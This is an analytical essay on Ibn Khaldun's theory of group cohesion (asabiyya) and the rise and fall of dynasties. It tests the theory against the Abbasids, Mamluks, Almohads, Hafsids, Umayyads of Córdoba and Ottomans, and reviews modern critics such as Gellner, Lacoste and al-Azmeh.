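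People can come to feel fused with their group without hardship. *Fusing concept to theory* (2025), a research review, describes two main routes to this feeling, a belief in common descent and a shared experience that changes people. These resemble Ibn Khaldun's two sources of asabiyya, kinship and close contact. The shared experience can also be pleasant. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (2025) cites work in which folk marches and religious celebrations made people feel more fused with their group. A court might therefore keep some of its cohesion by holding festivals, even without the hardship of desert life.

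People who live in comfort can also suffer together. In a survey of 1,632 people, *How shared suffering bonded Britons witnessing the Queen's funeral* found that those who felt intense sadness at Elizabeth II's funeral were more fused with their group and pledged more to a monarchist charity. Many of them presumably admired the Queen beforehand, which would explain both the sadness and the pledges. A pledge to charity also shows much less commitment than the willingness to die that Ibn Khaldun had in mind.

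In all this work, researchers looked at what happens when people go through something intense together. Ibn Khaldun's theory also requires a close group to lose cohesion when the hardship ends. The words "but not forever" in the title of the 2025 paper hint at this. If the bond fades unless people renew it, the conquerors themselves could begin to drift apart long before they had grandchildren raised in luxury.

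## How rulers replace their own kin, and how the dynasty falls

The ruler often breaks up the founding group himself, before it can slowly drift apart. In chapter 3, section 17, Ibn Khaldun says that a new ruler at first makes his kinsmen his ministers, generals and tax collectors. Once he feels secure, he pushes them away, and they "become, in fact, his enemies". They may still be as brave and energetic as they were during the conquest, but they share his descent, so they have as good a claim to the throne as he has.

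### Why the ruler turns on his relatives

Ibn Khaldun thinks rulers exclude their relatives partly out of pride (section 10). He considers it human nature for a man who can rule alone to refuse to share power. He also thinks a state needs one person in control, because several rulers who disagreed could destroy it, so even a modest ruler would have grounds for excluding his relatives. In section 45 he adds fear as a reason. The relatives resent seeing one of their own so firmly in power, and the ruler, worried about his throne, begins to kill them. A man who has lost his post has more reason to plot, which gives the ruler more reason to dismiss the man's brothers.

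The change also shows in how revenue is divided (section 39). At first the leader keeps little of it, because he needs his kinsmen and they can put pressure on him. His own secretaries and ministers are often poor. Once he has power over his kinsmen, he cuts them back to their official pay and keeps most of what remains, and the people around him grow rich.

While the whole group shares the glory, the ruler's kinsmen gladly risk their lives for it. Their children grow up thinking of their allowances as wages for military service, and Ibn Khaldun remarks that people rarely agree to die for pay.

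The ruler replaces his kin with clients, who have no claim to the throne and owe their position to him. Rulers might one day choose AI systems for the same reasons. But Ibn Khaldun doubts that clients can fully replace kin. Clients can come to share a family's asabiyya, but he says in section 18 that the bond is strong only if they joined before the family came to power. Those who join a king know that they are servants and are less attached to him.

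The older clients then cause the ruler the same trouble as his relatives did. They grew up with him and show him little deference, so he replaces them in turn with newer men who are more obedient but less attached to him. The Barmecides, a Persian family who served the Abbasid caliphs as ministers, rose when the caliphs kept Arabs out of high office. In 803 the caliph Harun al-Rashid destroyed them. Ibn Khaldun says this happened because they had taken control of the government and its revenue, and he dismisses a popular story that they fell over a love affair.

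Ibn Khaldun says that this process can begin with the first ruler or wait until the second or third, depending on how strongly the other families resist, but he thinks it is bound to happen. It doesn't require a weak or ignorant heir, because even a founder who never forgot how he had won, and who hated luxury, would have rivals among his cousins.

### The five stages

In section 15 Ibn Khaldun divides the life of a dynasty into five stages, without saying how long each lasts. During the conquest, the ruler shares everything he claims with his people, and their asabiyya is as strong as ever. He then takes sole control, using clients to keep his relatives from power and reserving the glory for his own household. This stage damages asabiyya most directly, although the ruler has never been stronger.

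In the third stage, the ruler enjoys a comfortable life. He balances his accounts, builds monuments, gives presents to foreign envoys, and pays his soldiers well and on time. The soldiers look splendid on parade and frighten hostile states, but by now they stay together mainly for the pay. In the fourth stage, a contented ruler lives at peace and copies his predecessors, which does little further harm to asabiyya but does not restore it.

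The ruler of the fifth stage wastes the treasure on his pleasures and his friends, and gives important business to favourites who cannot do it. He tries to get rid of the great clients he inherited, so they hate him and agree to withhold their support. He also loses some of his soldiers by spending their pay. The dynasty has relied on clients and paid troops since it lost its asabiyya, so these losses take away its remaining support.

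On this account, a dynasty looks its best after its asabiyya has already suffered the most damage. A historian who judged the dynasty by its buildings and treasury would therefore date the decline too late. He would probably also blame the spendthrift ruler at the end, who is easier to condemn, instead of the capable earlier ruler who did the damage by driving out his relatives.

### Ruling by habit

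Earlier in the same chapter, however, Ibn Khaldun says that an established dynasty can do without asabiyya (section 2). People find a new government strange and obey it only if forced. After several generations, nobody remembers a time before the ruling family, and its subjects will fight for it "as they would fight for the articles of faith". The rulers can then manage with clients and hired soldiers. The great-grandson who doesn't know how his family won obedience is therefore in less danger than he would be if his subjects remembered.

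This seems to make the exclusion of the ruler's kin harmless. The two claims are consistent if asabiyya originally both forced the population to submit and gave the ruler an army that would fight for him. Habit can later keep the population obedient, but it cannot stop an invader who never acquired the habit, and it does not guarantee that the ruler will control his own soldiers.

The Abbasid caliphs, who took power in 750, illustrate both claims. They killed or exiled many of their cousins, the descendants of the Prophet's uncle Abu Talib. One of them, Idris, escaped to Morocco in the 780s and founded a dynasty there with the support of Berber tribes, beyond the caliph's reach. Ibn Khaldun says that by the reign of al-Mu'tasim (833–842) the Arabs had lost their asabiyya, and the caliphs relied on Turks and other outsiders. Petry explains in *The Mamluk Sultanate* that the descendants of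 the Arab conquerors had largely merged with the local population, so the caliphs could no longer count on them. Slave soldiers from Central Asia owed their status to the man who bought them, so he expected them to be loyal.

The caliphs' Turkish guards did not stay loyal for long. In 861 they murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil, and army commanders then installed and deposed his successors. In 945 the Buyids, a family of soldiers from the mountains of northern Iran, took Baghdad, and the Seljuk Turks replaced them in 1055. Both ruled in the caliph's name and left him his title. Ibn Khaldun explains in section 20 that a strongman who tries to take the title as well gives the ruling family's supporters a reason to unite against him, so he does better to govern in the ruler's name.

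The caliphs regained some independence around Baghdad in the twelfth century but never recovered the empire. In 1258 the Mongols, who had never thought of the caliph as their ruler, captured the city and killed him. His family had kept the throne for some four hundred years after losing the group that won it for them. So Ibn Khaldun was right that a dynasty can survive on habit but loses most of its power.

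Together, the two claims make his theory harder to refute. If a dynasty lacks asabiyya, he can explain its fall by that lack and its survival by habit. A fair test would need signs of weakness that historians can date to before the fall, such as the ruler losing command of the army or the taxes of the provinces. The Abbasids showed both signs centuries before 1258.

### Why a weak dynasty can last

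A senile dynasty falls only when somebody attacks it (section 12), and challengers may be slow to come. In sections 47 and 48, Ibn Khaldun describes two kinds of people who found new dynasties. Governors of distant provinces stop obeying the ruler, but they are usually satisfied with what they have and don't attack the capital, so the state shrinks without falling. A rebel with a tribe or a religious cause does attack, but he rarely wins quickly. Many of his followers still feel they owe the old dynasty obedience. They have heard about its horses and weapons, and since the two sides have little contact, they don't know how weak it has become. The Abbasids' supporters spent at least ten years in Khurasan, in the east of the empire, before they defeated the previous dynasty, the Umayyads.

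The early Muslims beat the Persians and the Byzantines within three or four years. Ibn Khaldun calls this a miracle and therefore no guide to ordinary wars, but he didn't need to make an exception for it. The two empires had just fought each other for a quarter of a century, so the Muslims attacked when both were exhausted, which roughly fits his theory.

If the fall depends on a challenger, how long a dynasty lasts depends partly on its neighbours. A declining dynasty in a remote country might outlast a strong one that bordered the Mongols.

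### A remedy

Ibn Khaldun insists in section 44 that nobody can cure a dynasty's senility. A ruler who sees the problem cannot go back to coarse clothes and mixing with the people, because they would think him mad. Splendour has also taken the place of asabiyya in impressing his subjects, and if he gave it up they might become bold enough to rebel.

Yet in section 11 Ibn Khaldun describes a remedy that sometimes works, in which the ruler recruits outside soldiers who are used to hardship and relies on them instead of his own comfortable people. The rulers of Tunis, whom his family had served, did this with Arabs and Zanata Berbers, and he says their dynasty gained "another, new life, unaffected by senility". He adds that the remedy lasts only until God decides to end the dynasty, but this doesn't explain why it would stop working. His other example is Egypt, where the rulers went on recruiting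 for more than a century after his death.

### The Mamluks of Egypt

The sultans of Egypt before the Mamluks shared power with their relatives, but this was not safe either. Saladin, who took control of the country in 1169, gave important garrison towns to his relatives and kept the sultanate for himself. Petry describes how the branches of the family later quarrelled and tension grew between factions of the army. One of the last sultans, al-Salih Ayyub, responded by buying at least a thousand mamluks (the word means "owned") from the Turkish peoples of the steppe as his bodyguard.

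Al-Salih died in 1249, while his mamluks were fighting off a French crusade. His son Turan Shah arrived to take the throne and made clear that he meant to replace his father's officers with his own men. Ibn Khaldun treats this as normal for a ruler, but Turan Shah tried it before he was strong enough. The officers murdered him in May 1250, and mamluks ruled Egypt and Syria until 1517.

Ibn Khaldun admired the Mamluks. Petry quotes a passage from his history that describes how they recruited their soldiers. Ibn Khaldun wrote it years before he settled in Cairo and a Mamluk sultan made him a judge. Slave merchants brought young men to Egypt in batches, and government buyers inspected them and paid more than they were worth to strengthen their loyalty. The recruits lived in barracks, where they studied the Qur'an and then trained with the bow, sword and lance and on horseback. When the masters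 judged that their recruits were ready to die defending them, they doubled the recruits' pay and increased their grants of revenue from land. Some recruits rose to high office, and a few became sultan. Ibn Khaldun calls their slavery a blessing, and he thought they kept the virtues of nomads because they had never lived in luxury.

The training also kept the mamluks apart from the people they ruled. Mazor (2024) says it included polo, wrestling and hunting, and that native Arabs could not take part. The mamluks' patrons feared that soldiers who mixed with the locals would acquire other loyalties. This made the mamluks' own children a problem, because they grew up in Cairo as free Muslims. Jewish Virtual Library says that rulers found the sons less hardy and less loyal than their fathers, so rulers generally kept them out of the corps and bought new recruits from abroad. It calls the result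 a "one-generational, continually replicating military elite". A mamluk's son who wanted to be a soldier usually joined the *halqa*, an auxiliary force with poorer prospects.

### How far they kept their sons out

The exclusion was less strict than this suggests. In his second reign (1354–1361), Sultan Hasan promoted mamluks' sons to command a thousand men, one of the highest ranks in the army. Mazor (2014) cites studies that found such sons, as well as refugees from the Mongol lands, in the elite of an earlier sultan, al-Nasir Muhammad. A conference paper, *The Awlad al-Nas and their Agency*, criticises historians for accepting the medieval chroniclers' claim that the elite renewed itself only by buying new mamluks. Mamluks, who had arrived without kin, also gained families to depend on through marriage. According to Broadbridge, a sultan's male in-laws often served in the *halqa* and supported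 his family from there.

No rule barred a sultan's son from the throne either. *Nāṣir Muḥammad b. Qalāwūn and the Establishment of the Hereditary rule* (Erfani Parsa, Alemzadeh and colleagues) points out that two early sultans, Aybak and Baybars, failed to keep the throne in their families. But Qalawun became sultan in 1279, and his descendants reigned until 1382, with a few interruptions.

For the second half of that time they did not really rule. Qalawun's son al-Nasir Muhammad held power firmly for 31 years in his third reign, until he died in 1341. Eight of his sons, two grandsons and two great-grandsons followed him over the next 41 years (Bauden 2009, *The Sons of al-Nāṣir Muḥammad and the Politics of Puppets*). Historians generally regard them as puppets whom senior officers put on the throne and removed as they liked. Historians usually blame the sultans' youth, and Bauden suggests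 that a lack of proper training may have mattered too.

This case is close to an experiment on Ibn Khaldun's theory, because in the same state the throne passed by descent and the command of the army mostly did not. Qalawun's family lost real power in its third generation, about when Ibn Khaldun would expect, while the officers kept theirs. But the experiment isn't clean, because the officers had good reason to choose boys they could control, and a child on the throne is weak in any generation.

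In 1382 Barquq, an officer who had come to Egypt as a slave, took the throne from the last of these boys. The regime lasted another 135 years.

### Did recruitment prevent the decline?

Mamluk rule lasted 267 years, more than twice the 120 that Ibn Khaldun allows a dynasty. Recruitment seems to deal with the causes of decline that depend on upbringing, because each intake was a first generation in these respects. A recruit had started as a slave and competed for his rank, so he could not take it for granted. He had spent his childhood outside the city, and his training kept up the skills he would have lost in a settled life.

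Recruitment did much less to prevent quarrels over power. Mamluks were loyal chiefly to the master who had bought and freed them, and to the comrades who had served him alongside them. When he died, his successor had his own men to reward. According to one account reported in Mazor (2014), al-Nasir Muhammad secured his long reign by getting rid of his father's mamluks and promoting his own, although evidence of a more mixed elite complicates this. The conflict Ibn Khaldun describes between a ruler and his kin thus became one between old clients and new ones, and it could recur with every sultan.

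Infighting among the Mamluks began early. In September 1260 Sultan Qutuz defeated a Mongol army at Ayn Jalut in Palestine, which must have been a good test of his soldiers' quality. Within two months his own officers murdered him. One of them was Baybars, who had expected to become governor of Aleppo but was not appointed. Petry says the others swore loyalty to Baybars as sultan only after he recognised their rights as his peers.

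The system was also expensive, because the sultans had to keep buying soldiers. In the fifteenth century, after invasions, tribal revolts and natural disasters, they were chronically short of money. Sultan Barsbay made much of the trade with Europe a state monopoly, the kind of measure Ibn Khaldun had warned rulers against.

The regime lasted only partly because of its soldiers. In section 9, Ibn Khaldun says that Egypt is also easy to govern because it has few tribes that could rebel. It "has a sultan and subjects". By his theory, a ruling group there could lose much of its strength before anyone inside the country took advantage. But the Mamluks also defeated strong foreign enemies, which a senile regime could hardly have done.

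The Ottoman Turks conquered the Mamluks in 1516 and 1517. The Mamluk governor of Aleppo, Khair Bey, deserted to the Ottomans, who later made him governor of Egypt. That looks like a failure of asabiyya. But the Ottomans also had many more cannon and handguns, which might have beaten even a united army of horsemen. The defeat also doesn't prove that recruited soldiers must eventually decline, since the Janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's best infantry, were themselves slaves whom he had taken as boys and trained.

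## How well the cycle fits the dynasties of history

Ibn Khaldun meant his theory for ruling families, so six dynasties make a fairer test than the Mamluks, who were hardly a family. Four of the six ruled in north-west Africa, the region he knew best: the Almoravids, the Almohads, the Marinids of Fez and the Hafsids of Tunis. The other two are the Umayyads of Córdoba, who ruled Muslim Spain, and the Ottomans, who started with a small principality in Anatolia and whose empire lasted five centuries after his death. These six famous cases can show whether dynasties fell for the reasons he gave, but not how often the theory holds.

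### Six dynasties

Each dynasty's span in the table runs from the year the family began to rule independently to the year its last ruler lost the throne. Generation counts follow the ruling line and are approximate where cousins succeeded each other.

| Dynasty | Founding | End | Years | Generations | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almoravids | 1053 | 1147 | 94 | 3–4 | The Almohads took Marrakesh |
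| Almohads | 1147 | 1269 | 122 | 5 | The Marinids took Marrakesh |
| Marinids | 1244 | 1465 | 221 | 7 | A revolt in Fez killed the last sultan |
| Hafsids | 1229 | 1574 | 345 | about 12 | The Ottomans took Tunis |
| Umayyads of Córdoba | 756 | 1031 | 275 | 11 | Civil war, after which the city's leading men abolished the caliphate |
| Ottomans | about 1299 | 1922 | 623 | 21 | Defeat in the First World War, after which the Turkish assembly abolished the sultanate |

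Only the Almoravids and the Almohads ended anywhere near 120 years. The other four lasted between 221 and 623.

Some of these figures depend on which dates count as a dynasty's beginning and end. *The Contemporary Significance of Ibn Khaldun for Decolonial Sociology* (Alatas, 2020) dates the Marinids from 1213 to 1524, a span of 311 years. A historian who started with their capture of Marrakesh in 1269 and stopped in 1465 would count 196 years, and no reasonable choice of dates would give as few as 120.

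The generations fit badly too. Dividing each dynasty's length by its number of generations gives 24 to 32 years per generation, not the forty that Ibn Khaldun assumed, so three generations would last only 72 to 96 years. The Almohads lasted almost exactly as long as he said a dynasty should, but took five generations. The Almoravids had about the right number of generations but fell 25 years early. No dynasty in the table matches both the length and the number of generations he predicted. However, his forty years describe how long a whole people takes to replace itself, which may differ from the gap between a ruler and his son.

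### Where lost cohesion explains the fall

The Almoravids came from the Sanhaja Berbers of the western Sahara, whom a preacher called Ibn Yasin had united in a strict religious movement. Yusuf ibn Tashfin, who conquered Morocco and then Muslim Spain, had grown up in the desert. His son Ali, who was born in the port of Ceuta and reigned for 37 years, came to rely partly on Christian mercenaries. In the 1120s another preacher, Ibn Tumart, raised the Masmuda Berbers of the Atlas mountains against him. They failed to take Marrakesh in 1130 and took it only 17 years later, which fits Ibn Khaldun's remark that a rebel with a tribe behind him rarely wins quickly. But the Almoravids were also defending Spain, where Aragon had taken Zaragoza in 1118, and an army fighting on two continents might have lost even if it had stayed united.

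The Almohads are a better case for the theory, because their rulers broke up the group that had put them in power. Ibn Tumart's successor, Abd al-Mu'min, was not one of the Masmuda. He brought in his own tribesmen as a guard and left the throne to his sons. When one of his descendants died without an heir in 1224, the princes and the sheikhs of the founding tribes fought over the succession. One prince, al-Ma'mun, took Marrakesh with cavalry lent by the king of Castile, executed many of the sheikhs and publicly rejected Ibn Tumart's teaching. The governor of Tunis then stopped recognising him and founded the Hafsid dynasty. The Almohads had lost a major battle to the Christian kings at Las Navas de Tolosa in 1212, but they kept most of Muslim Spain until they started fighting each other.

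Friedrich Engels described the same pattern in a passage that Alatas quotes. Townspeople grow rich and lax about religious law, and poor Bedouin unite under a prophet to punish them and take their wealth. A hundred years later the conquerors are as rich and lax as the townspeople were, and another prophet appears. Engels's examples included the Almoravids and the Almohads. He did not mention Ibn Khaldun, though Alatas thinks Engels or Marx may have heard of him.

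These two were the only dynasties in the table that came to power directly through a preacher's movement. They might therefore have been short-lived less because of luxury than because religious zeal is hard to pass on to people who did not choose it. Ibn Khaldun could accept this, since he knew that religious commitment fades, but the 120-year rule would then describe religious movements rather than dynasties in general.

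### Dynasties that recovered

The Marinids had no such movement, and they lost power roughly when the theory predicts. In 1358, 114 years after their founding, a vizier strangled Sultan Abu Inan, who was keeping Ibn Khaldun in prison. The family kept the title for 107 years after Abu Inan's death, but for most of the next century viziers chose the sultans and governed for them. Ibn Khaldun describes this condition in chapter 3, section 19, where a guardian accustoms a child ruler to luxury until the boy believes that his share in government consists of sitting on the throne and shaking hands.

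The end of the Marinid dynasty fits Ibn Khaldun's theory less well. He thought that townspeople could not fight for themselves, but the people of Fez, under leaders who claimed descent from the Prophet, rebelled and killed the last sultan. They held the city for only about seven years. The Wattasids, a Berber clan related to the Marinids, then took it, so a group with tribal support did win in the end.

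The Hafsids of Tunis recovered from a defeat that would otherwise have made them one of Ibn Khaldun's best examples. In 1347, after they had ruled for 118 years, the Marinid army took their capital, where Ibn Khaldun was a student. Arab tribes defeated the Marinids the following year, and the Hafsids returned to power. In 1370 Abu al-Abbas, from about the sixth generation, reunited their lands, and his successors were strong rulers until 1488.

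Ibn Khaldun saw this recovery up close. He had joined Prince Abu al-Abbas when he changed sides in 1366, and he later gave him a copy of the *Muqaddimah*. The outside soldiers whom Ibn Khaldun credited with reviving the dynasty probably contributed to the recovery. The weakness of the Marinids in Fez must also have helped, since they had occupied Tunis twice and could no longer do so.

The Hafsids finally fell because Spain and the Ottoman Empire fought over Tunis for forty years. Both had fleets, cannon and much larger revenues, so the Hafsids would have been in trouble however united they were. Differences in military technology mattered a great deal by 1574, but Ibn Khaldun's theory leaves them out. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, points out this omission in his online notes on *ibn Khaldûn* and says it is probably because Ibn Khaldun never saw any differences that mattered.

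The Umayyads of Córdoba recovered even later in their history. The rebel Ibn Hafsun held out in the southern mountains from about 880, and by 900 the ruler controlled little beyond his capital. Abd al-Rahman III, of the eighth generation, came to the throne in 912. He took the rebels' stronghold in 928 and declared himself caliph the next year, and the dynasty's power was at its height during his reign. By Ibn Khaldun's account, a prince whose family had lived in palaces for 150 years should not have wanted to fight for his inheritance or managed to win it back.

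The collapse seems to fit the theory much better. Abd al-Rahman's grandson inherited as a child, and from 978 his chief minister, al-Mansur, ruled in his place. Ibn Khaldun lists this among his examples of guardians who take over. Al-Mansur relied heavily on Berber soldiers from Africa. In 1008 one of al-Mansur's sons made the caliph name him as heir, and within months Córdoba rose against the son. Ibn Khaldun predicts this in section 20 for a strongman who seeks the royal title as well as the power. In the civil war that followed, the Berber troops sacked the city. Ibn Khaldun's theory explains how the dynasty fell, but not why it fell after 250 years rather than 120.

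Ibn Khaldun does have an answer of sorts in chapter 3, section 8, where he says that large groups found long-lived dynasties. He argues that collapse starts in the outer provinces and that each takes time to break away, so a state with many provinces lasts longer. In the previous section he contrasts the Persians, who lost everything when the Muslims took their capital, with the Byzantines, who lost Syria but still had Constantinople. This is a sensible point about geography, but to apply it to Spain, he counts the Umayyads there and the Abbasids in Baghdad as one long-lived Arab dynasty, even though the Abbasids had come to power by slaughtering the Umayyad family and a survivor had fled to Spain.

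### The Ottoman exception

The Ottoman dynasty nearly fell during Ibn Khaldun's lifetime. In 1401 he met the Central Asian conqueror Timur outside Damascus. *Ibn Khaldun and the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Stone, 2006) describes how an Egyptian delegation had tried to persuade Timur to spare the city. Timur sacked it, and the next year he defeated the Ottomans at Ankara and captured Sultan Bayezid. Bayezid belonged to the fourth generation of the dynasty, which had been founded about a century earlier, and many of his Anatolian troops deserted him during the battle. His sons then fought each other for eleven years.

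The Ottoman dynasty survived its defeat by Timur in 1402 and the civil war between the sultan's sons. One of the sons, Mehmed I, reunited the state in 1413, and his grandson Mehmed II took Constantinople in 1453. Later sultans ruled from Hungary to Yemen. If the dynasty had been senile in Ibn Khaldun's sense, the defeat and civil war should have ended it.

The Ottomans also excluded their kin from power and relied on clients as a matter of policy, which Ibn Khaldun thought would destroy a dynasty. A new sultan normally had his brothers killed, and a law code of Mehmed II, the conqueror of Constantinople, expressly permitted it. Slaves, including the janissaries, staffed much of the army and the government. After about 1600 the family usually locked its princes up instead of killing them, and the throne went to the eldest. The dynasty still kept the throne for centuries. Ibn Khaldun could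 reply that it kept bringing in fresh recruits, his own remedy for senility, but he thought that remedy was temporary, and here it would have to explain most of six hundred years of rule.

### Ottoman officials read Ibn Khaldun

Stone says that the Ottomans took more interest in Ibn Khaldun's theory than anyone else, because it seemed to describe their own state. *Ibn Khaldunism in the 16th and 17th Century Ottoman Letters* traces the idea that society is a body that grows, stops growing and decays in the work of the Ottoman writers Kınalızade Ali, a moralist, Katip Çelebi, a scholar and finance clerk, and Naima, a court historian.

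Katip Çelebi wrote a short treatise in 1653, after a meeting of officials about the budget deficit. He compared the treasury to a stomach and the classes of society to the humours of the body, and he thought the Ottoman state needed treatment suited to its age. This is a considerable change from Ibn Khaldun's theory, which holds that nobody can cure a dynasty's senility. An official who wanted reform could hardly tell the sultan that it was pointless. Katip Çelebi held that states, like people, have stronger or weaker constitutions, and that a good doctor can postpone the end.

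The Ottoman historian Naima, writing soon after the Ottomans gave up Hungary by treaty in 1699, used Ibn Khaldun's five stages to defend making peace. He argued that a state past its youth should stop fighting and put its finances in order. Marinos Sariyannis, in *A History of Ottoman Political Thought up to the Early Nineteenth Century*, discusses Naima in a chapter subtitled "Innovation Justified". A theory of inevitable decline had become an argument for changing old practices, on the ground that what suited the founders no longer suited their descendants. In the 1860s Mahmud Nedim, a future grand vizier, still divided Ottoman history into such stages, this time to criticize the new bureaucracy.

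It is uncertain how much of this came from Ibn Khaldun. The historian Cornell Fleischer argued in 1983 that Ottoman writers welcomed the *Muqaddimah* because they already had very similar ideas about the growth and decay of dynasties. Erginbas (2019), in *Ibn Khaldunism in the Seventeenth Century*, accepts that this may be true of many writers, but looks for concepts specific to Ibn Khaldun in one of Katip Çelebi's histories.

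For much of the twentieth century, historians treated these writers as good witnesses for the theory, since they lived in the state that was supposedly declining. According to the standard account, which Bernard Lewis set out in an influential 1958 article, the empire declined in almost every respect after Suleiman the Magnificent died in 1566. Much of that account closely resembles Ibn Khaldun's theory: the sultans became incompetent because they grew up in confinement, the janissaries became shopkeepers, and the cavalry and the tax system decayed.

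From the late 1970s, historians working in the Ottoman archives refuted this account. They found that complaints about moral decay were a literary convention even in Suleiman's reign. Mustafa Ali, one of the most quoted complainers, was bitter because he kept missing promotions. Janissaries had been trading since the fifteenth century without any obvious harm to their discipline. The old cavalry shrank because the army needed more infantry with muskets, and by the 1690s infantry made up 50 to 60% of the army, about the same share as in the Austrian forces. Specialists now generally reject the idea of a continuous decline from 1566.

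These historians accept that the Ottoman Empire eventually became weaker than its rivals. Many of them date the change to the 1760s, after a long peace on the European frontier from 1740 to 1768. The peace resembles Ibn Khaldun's tranquillity, but they attribute the change to the new methods that other European armies had learned in the Seven Years' War, which the Ottomans had stayed out of. A group can fall behind in this way without becoming softer or less united.

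The Ottoman case therefore counts against the theory more than it used to. Under the old account, the empire decayed as Ibn Khaldun predicted, only slowly. But some of the evidence for that decay came from men who had read him or shared his assumptions, and their expectations shaped what they saw.

### What modern scholars have made of the theory

Ernest Gellner, a philosopher and anthropologist, was probably the theory's most influential modern defender. According to Kropáček, Gellner built his own model from Ibn Khaldun's contrast between tribe and town, David Hume's theory of religion, and fieldwork in Morocco. In *Muslim Society* (1981), he argued that a state in the arid zone could tax the towns and the plains near them but could not disarm the tribes beyond. The tribesmen governed themselves, so they had to stick together. Townspeople could not build the same cohesion, because a ruler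 who protected them would not let them organise for war. Every dynasty therefore came from a tribe, and the tribes outside the walls were a supply of possible successors. Critical Muslim quotes Gellner's praise for Ibn Khaldun's account of "one extremely important kind of society".

That phrase limits the claim, but Gellner did not always keep to the limit. He recognised that the Ottomans did not fit, and explained them by their slave soldiers and officials, an elite without kin of the sort Plato had recommended. In *Ernest Gellner's Sociology of Islam*, Sami Zubaida objects that Gellner concedes this exception, then forgets it and generalises about all Muslim societies, past and present. The exception is a large one, since the Ottomans ruled much of the Muslim world for centuries. Johann Arnason and Georg Stauth similarly argue in *Civilization and State Formation in the Islamic Context*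 that Gellner turned an analysis of particular states into a general mechanism, and that the loss is most obvious in his treatment of the Ottoman Empire. *Gellner and Islam* finds his models too simple even for North Africa, because he often writes as if tribes were the only organisations outside the state's control. The townsmen who brought down the last Marinid sultan are one counterexample.

Yves Lacoste, a French geographer influenced by Marx, applied the theory only to medieval North Africa. In a 1966 book, he argued that Ibn Khaldun had explained why the region failed to develop a stable state. Its rulers depended on tribes, whose chiefs had armed followers, and on profits from the Saharan gold trade. No landed or commercial class was strong enough to support the state without the tribes. A ruler who wanted to govern properly had to break the solidarity of the tribe that had brought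 him to power, but he had nothing to replace it with. Luxury matters much less in this version of the theory. It accounts well for the Almohads, who destroyed their own sheikhs, but has more difficulty with the fifteenth-century Hafsids, who ruled a similar society and stayed in power.

Aziz al-Azmeh doubted that the theory was sociology. In two books of the early 1980s, he criticised modern scholars for finding their own ideas in Ibn Khaldun. He argued that the *Muqaddimah* is about the dynasty as Muslim chroniclers described it, a story that begins when a family takes power and ends when it loses power. In his view, its explanations belong to the natural philosophy of the time, in which things that come into being also decay. If al-Azmeh is right, Ibn Khaldun did not estimate the three generations from data, and comparing them with a table of dates tests something he did not quite intend.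 Still, Ibn Khaldun says that his rule usually holds, and he invites readers to check his claims against the histories they have.

Robert Irwin also warned against making Ibn Khaldun too modern. In the conclusion of his biography of Ibn Khaldun, reproduced in *Ibn Khaldun by Robert Irwin* (Shaplin, 2018), Irwin compares him to Darwin, Marx and Durkheim as a builder of powerful models but says his models cannot apply to modern societies. Irwin thinks many difficulties come from treating Ibn Khaldun as more systematic than he was. Ibn Khaldun wrote his book over many years and in several places, and he is inconsistent about what asabiyya means, whether the Mamluk system could escape decay, and whether the cycle applies outside the Maghrib.

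Alatas is more hopeful. He argues that social scientists have praised Ibn Khaldun as a forerunner but hardly ever used his theory, largely because they take their theories from Europeans. Ibn Khaldun himself put the model in the *Muqaddimah* and the facts in the later books of his history, and seldom applied the model to the facts. Alatas's example is the Ziyadids, who ruled Yemen under the Abbasids from the early ninth century. Ibn Khaldun lists their rulers but says nothing about their asabiyya or why it declined.

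The list of rulers is suggestive, though. Ibn Ziyad founded the dynasty, and his son and then two grandsons succeeded him. The next ruler was a child, and freed slaves governed from then until the dynasty ended in 1016 or 1017. The family lost real power in its fourth generation, as the theory predicts. Alatas chose the case to show a gap in the history, not to prove the theory, so it is slightly better evidence than an example picked by a supporter. But a child can come to the throne by chance, and one more case doesn't settle much. Alatas is right that somebody should study such cases systematically.

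### Did he generalise from one region?

Critics often say that Ibn Khaldun mistook a local pattern for a law of history. In the Maghrib, armed tribes surrounded weak cities, a situation very different from that in most of Europe or China. José Ortega y Gasset, a Spanish philosopher whose 1934 essay Alatas discusses, was struck that Melilla, a Spanish town on the Moroccan coast, had stayed behind its walls for centuries with hardly any peaceful contact with the country outside. He thought Ibn Khaldun had explained that this happened because nomads made the states in such places and settled people made the society.

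The period was unusual as well. Alatas's book *Ibn Khaldun* points out that the Maghrib had been more prosperous in earlier centuries than it was in the fourteenth, and the Black Death had just killed a large part of the population. In a passage that Stone reprints, Ibn Khaldun says that the plague overtook dynasties "at the time of their senility", so he thought they were already failing. That would be hard to tell, because a plague that kills taxpayers and soldiers empties the treasury and shrinks the army whatever the state of the ruling group. His own career may also have coloured his view. *The Authoritarian State in the Muslim World* notes that the rulers he advised early in life all lost their struggles for power. Abu al-Abbas, whom he briefly served, was an exception, but Ibn Khaldun still saw more failure than most.

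Ibn Khaldun has a good reply to part of this in chapter 3, section 9, where he says that a country with many tribes is harder to rule. The Berbers rebelled against the Arabs repeatedly, because whenever one tribe was destroyed another took its place. Iraq and Syria gave the same conquerors little trouble, since their people lived in towns and villages and had nobody to lead a resistance once the old armies had gone. He says that by his own day Syria and Muslim Spain were as easy to rule as Egypt, for the same reason. His theory therefore implies that dynasties should last longer where tribes are few, and he would not have been surprised that a state with a large settled population outlived the Almohads.

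Restricting the theory to tribal North Africa excludes the Ottomans, but this reply is less convincing because the rule also fails there. The Marinids and the Hafsids, two dynasties Ibn Khaldun worked for, ruled among the tribes he had in mind and lasted 221 and 345 years.

### Could any dynasty prove him wrong?

Ibn Khaldun allows so many exceptions that a critic may question whether any dynasty could contradict his rule. He lets the number of generations vary, and he allows a dynasty to last more than 120 years if nobody attacks it, if it is very large, or if its ruler finds tough new soldiers. Each exception is reasonable by itself, but together they cover nearly every entry in the table.

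His idea of senility makes a match even easier to find. All four of the long-lived dynasties had a serious crisis at about the time he would expect, near year 120. The Ottomans had theirs after 103 years, the Marinids after 114, the Hafsids after 118 and the Umayyads after about 124. But these matches could be chance. If serious crises came at random, once every 25 years on average, each dynasty would have about an 80% chance of at least one between years 100 and 140, and the chance that all four had one in that period would be about 40%.

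The exceptions are less of a problem if historians apply them before they look at the outcome. The historical record includes whether anyone attacked a dynasty, how large its territory was at the start, and often where it found its soldiers. The claim that old dynasties lose to attackers whom young ones would have beaten could be false, so it is much more informative than the claim that no dynasty falls until somebody attacks it.

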